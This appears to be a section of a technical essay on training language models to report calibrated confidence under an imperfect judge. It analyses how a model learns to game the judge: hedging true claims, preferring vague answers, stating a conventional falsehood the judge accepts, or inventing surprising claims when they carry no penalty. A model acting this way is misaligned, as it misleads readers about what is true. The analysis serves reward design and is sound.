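Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and measured how much its ratio of right to wrong answers improved when it could decline to answer. On a hard set of competition problems, the ratio improved by 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5, a leading model of 2025. If the logarithm is natural, the ratio grew by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 1.2 for GPT-5. They also trained a version that marks individual uncertain claims, so a reader sees the whole answer and which parts to doubt. Its improvement was smaller, at 0.183, but still larger than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, at 0.019.

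Che and colleagues use a similar reward to prevent the collapse into silence they had found. The model must always answer during training, so it can't drift toward "I don't know." It earns a weighted reward for being right plus a Brier score on its confidence. After training, the system withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold. They show that the weight on correctness should be greater than 1, so that getting more answers right always raises the reward, and they used 2.

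On the mix of questions that had led the earlier 1.5-billion-parameter models to stop answering, the share answered rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% answered and 94% accuracy. The confidence came from the model's internal activations, so the experiments did not test whether a model would put the same number in its answer.

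### The best report when the judge errs

All of these methods had a reliable way to check answers. If a judge decides whether a claim is right, the model gets the most reward by predicting the judge. The best stated confidence is the probability that the claim passes:

$$s^* = q(1-\alpha) + (1-q)\,m.$$

If a judge flags 40% of the true claims a model is certain of, the model learns to report 60% confidence in them. The 60% is a hedge, though it needn't reflect any doubt about the claims. Tan and colleagues describe proper scoring rules that are more forgiving of overconfidence or of underconfidence, but switching between them wouldn't help, because 60% is the best report under all of them.

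This is still better than the penalty in one respect. In the opening case, where α is 0.3, stating the claim earned −0.5 on average and silence earned 0. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, the model would state the claim with 70% confidence and earn 0.7² = 0.49, so it would no longer do better by staying silent. The reader would get the true claim with a stated confidence that is too low. If the system then withheld everything below 80%, the reader would not see the claim.

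If α and m were the same for every claim, a designer could undo the distortion by turning the formula around:

$$q = \frac{s-m}{1-m-\alpha}.$$

With α = 0.4 and m = 0.1, a stated 60% would convert back to 100%. But suppose α is 0.4 only for surprising claims and 0.01 for ordinary ones. A stated 60% could come from a surprising claim that the model is certain of, or from an ordinary claim with a credence of about 56%. The reader can't tell which from the number alone, even with a conversion formula.

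A vague claim can still earn more than a precise one. The reward is the square of the chance of passing, so if the judge passes "in 1887" 70% of the time and "in the 1880s" 99% of the time, the two earn 0.49 and 0.98. An answer key that requires the year would remove this advantage. A reward for detail could also offset it, though such rewards have led models to pad their answers. Che and colleagues limit their claims to cases where a program does the grading, because a judge that gives credit for hedged text weakens the scoring rule.

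A false claim can earn the higher reward in the same way. If the judge accepts the conventional but wrong answer 90% of the time, stating it with 90% confidence earns 0.81, while a surprising truth that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns 0.36. The rule still gives the highest reward to the answer the judge is most likely to accept, but that is no longer the answer most likely to be true.

Developers can avoid relying on a judge by training confidence only on questions with a reliable answer key, in the hope that the model stays calibrated on other questions. The evidence is encouraging but incomplete. When Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA model on six other question sets, its calibration error averaged 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 for the untrained model. That is still much worse than its error of 0.03 on HotpotQA. Wu and colleagues' mathematics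 model was about as well calibrated on short factual questions as Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it knew far fewer of the answers. Neither experiment tested surprising claims separately or added a judge-based honesty penalty, which could make calibration worse again.

### Better evidence and second checks

Adjusting the reward can't supply facts that the judge lacks, so the most direct remedy is to lower α. Giving the judge a reference answer can help a lot, as it did for the former-state capitals in Yue and Vance's experiments. The model's own majority-vote answer can be used as the reference.

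The reference answers have to be correct. Zhu and Kang checked 600 database questions by hand and found errors in the answer keys for 372. Models trained on the corrected keys were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate than models trained on the originals, a gain that the reward correction had not produced. Reference answers also help with softer grading. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which graders worked from written lists of criteria. Models trained with lists based on reference answers scored 35.9 on a medical benchmark, compared with 32.0 for models trained with lists written without them.

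Training with a more accurate judge doesn't always produce a much better model. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, a trained checker that classified answers far more accurately than a standard program, improved the model trained with it by only 0.8 points. In another study they cite, judges right at most 81% of the time left a model worse than before training, while judges right at least 92% of the time improved it. These results measure task accuracy, so they don't show how much a better judge reduces hedging under a penalty.

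A cheaper option is to apply a second check only to flagged claims, before the penalty. Let u be the share of wrongful flags that the second check upholds, and w the share of deserved flags that it upholds. The false-positive rate then falls from α to uα, and the share of lies caught falls from 1 − m to w(1 − m). The ratio that determines whether any penalty works becomes

$$\frac{w}{u}\cdot\frac{1-m}{\alpha}.$$

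The range therefore widens whenever the second check upholds deserved flags more often than wrongful ones. There was no workable penalty with α = 0.2, m = 0.2, h = 0.8 and g = 1. If the second check upholds 30% of wrongful flags and 90% of deserved ones, α falls to 0.06 and the judge catches 72% of lies, so a penalty C between 1.39 and 3.33 works.

If the second judge has no more information than the first, it will repeat most of the first judge's mistakes. If it upholds 80% of wrongful flags, for example, α falls only to 0.16, the upper limit is 1.25, and there is still no workable penalty. That much overlap is realistic, since Yue and Vance's judges mostly rejected the same right answers. A second check on recent news should therefore use a search or a different source of evidence, not just a second model with the same training data.

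Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, tested a second check on math answers. A program compared answers with a key, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on examples of right answers in unusual forms, rechecked every answer the program rejected. The second check added 6% to training time. Average accuracy over four sets of problems rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another.

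Most of that gain came from one set, which Xu and colleagues had built from problems whose answers are hard for a program to recognize. Accuracy on that set rose from 58.6% to 68.7% and from 62.7% to 69.1%. Changes on the other sets were mixed, with some small losses. This makes sense because a second check can only help where the first one was wrong. It also suggests that an average over all claims would understate the benefit for surprising ones. But Gupta and Joshi note that Xu and colleagues don't report how often the second model passes wrong answers. Without that figure, we can't calculate w or tell whether the check would weaken a penalty on lies.

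In Cai and colleagues' experiment, rechecking with the same small model did not help by itself, and accuracy fell for three of the four models. In the run with the smallest Qwen model, the second check reviewed rejections of about 8% of all sampled answers and overturned 23% of them, so it changed roughly 2% of the rewards. Because so few answers were rechecked, the experiment is weak evidence about what happens when every flag is rechecked.

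Both experiments rewarded right answers and didn't penalize wrong ones, and neither model could earn any reward by abstaining. The results show that second checks can improve learning, but they don't show how much those checks reduce hedging.

### Counting errors by kind of claim

The limits on C depend on α for each kind of claim the model can recognize, so the designer has to measure α separately for each kind. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the trained model's own outputs, at the start and end of training, broken down by category. They also recommend tracking a trusted reward alongside the one used for training. The starting figures are especially useful because training can hide the judge's errors on surprising claims.

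α, the share of correct answers that the program rejects, is easy to confuse with the share of rejected answers that are correct. The earlier figure of 38.5%, from an audit by Xu and colleagues, is the second rate. Suppose a program passes 60 of 100 answers, all of them right, and rejects 40. If 38.5% of the rejected answers are right, the program has rejected about 15 of about 75 right answers, so α is about 20%. To calculate α, the designer therefore needs to know how many true claims passed as well as how many were flagged.

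A small sample can rule out the worst cases. Zhu and Kang checked 100 of their judge's verdicts by hand, found no errors and concluded with 95% confidence that the error rate was at most 3%. Similarly, if the judge flags none of n verified true claims of one kind, α for that kind is probably below 3/n. With h = 0.8 and a flag penalty of 2, plain true claims are worth making only if α is below 10%, so 30 true claims without a flag would be enough. A penalty of 4 would take 60. Someone other than the judge has to verify the claims, and the sample should contain only claims in which the model has high confidence, since those are the ones worth protecting.

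A single penalty may not work for every kind of claim. With g = 1, m = 0.2 and h = 0.8, the penalty for a flag can be between 1.25 and 20 for ordinary claims with α = 0.01. For surprising claims with α = 0.4, it can be at most 0.5, which is too little to deter lies. The designer could send flags on surprising claims to a better-informed check and apply the penalty only if the check confirms them. Dropping the penalty for surprising claims altogether would keep the true ones plain, but a model that can recognize such claims could then make them up without risking a penalty.
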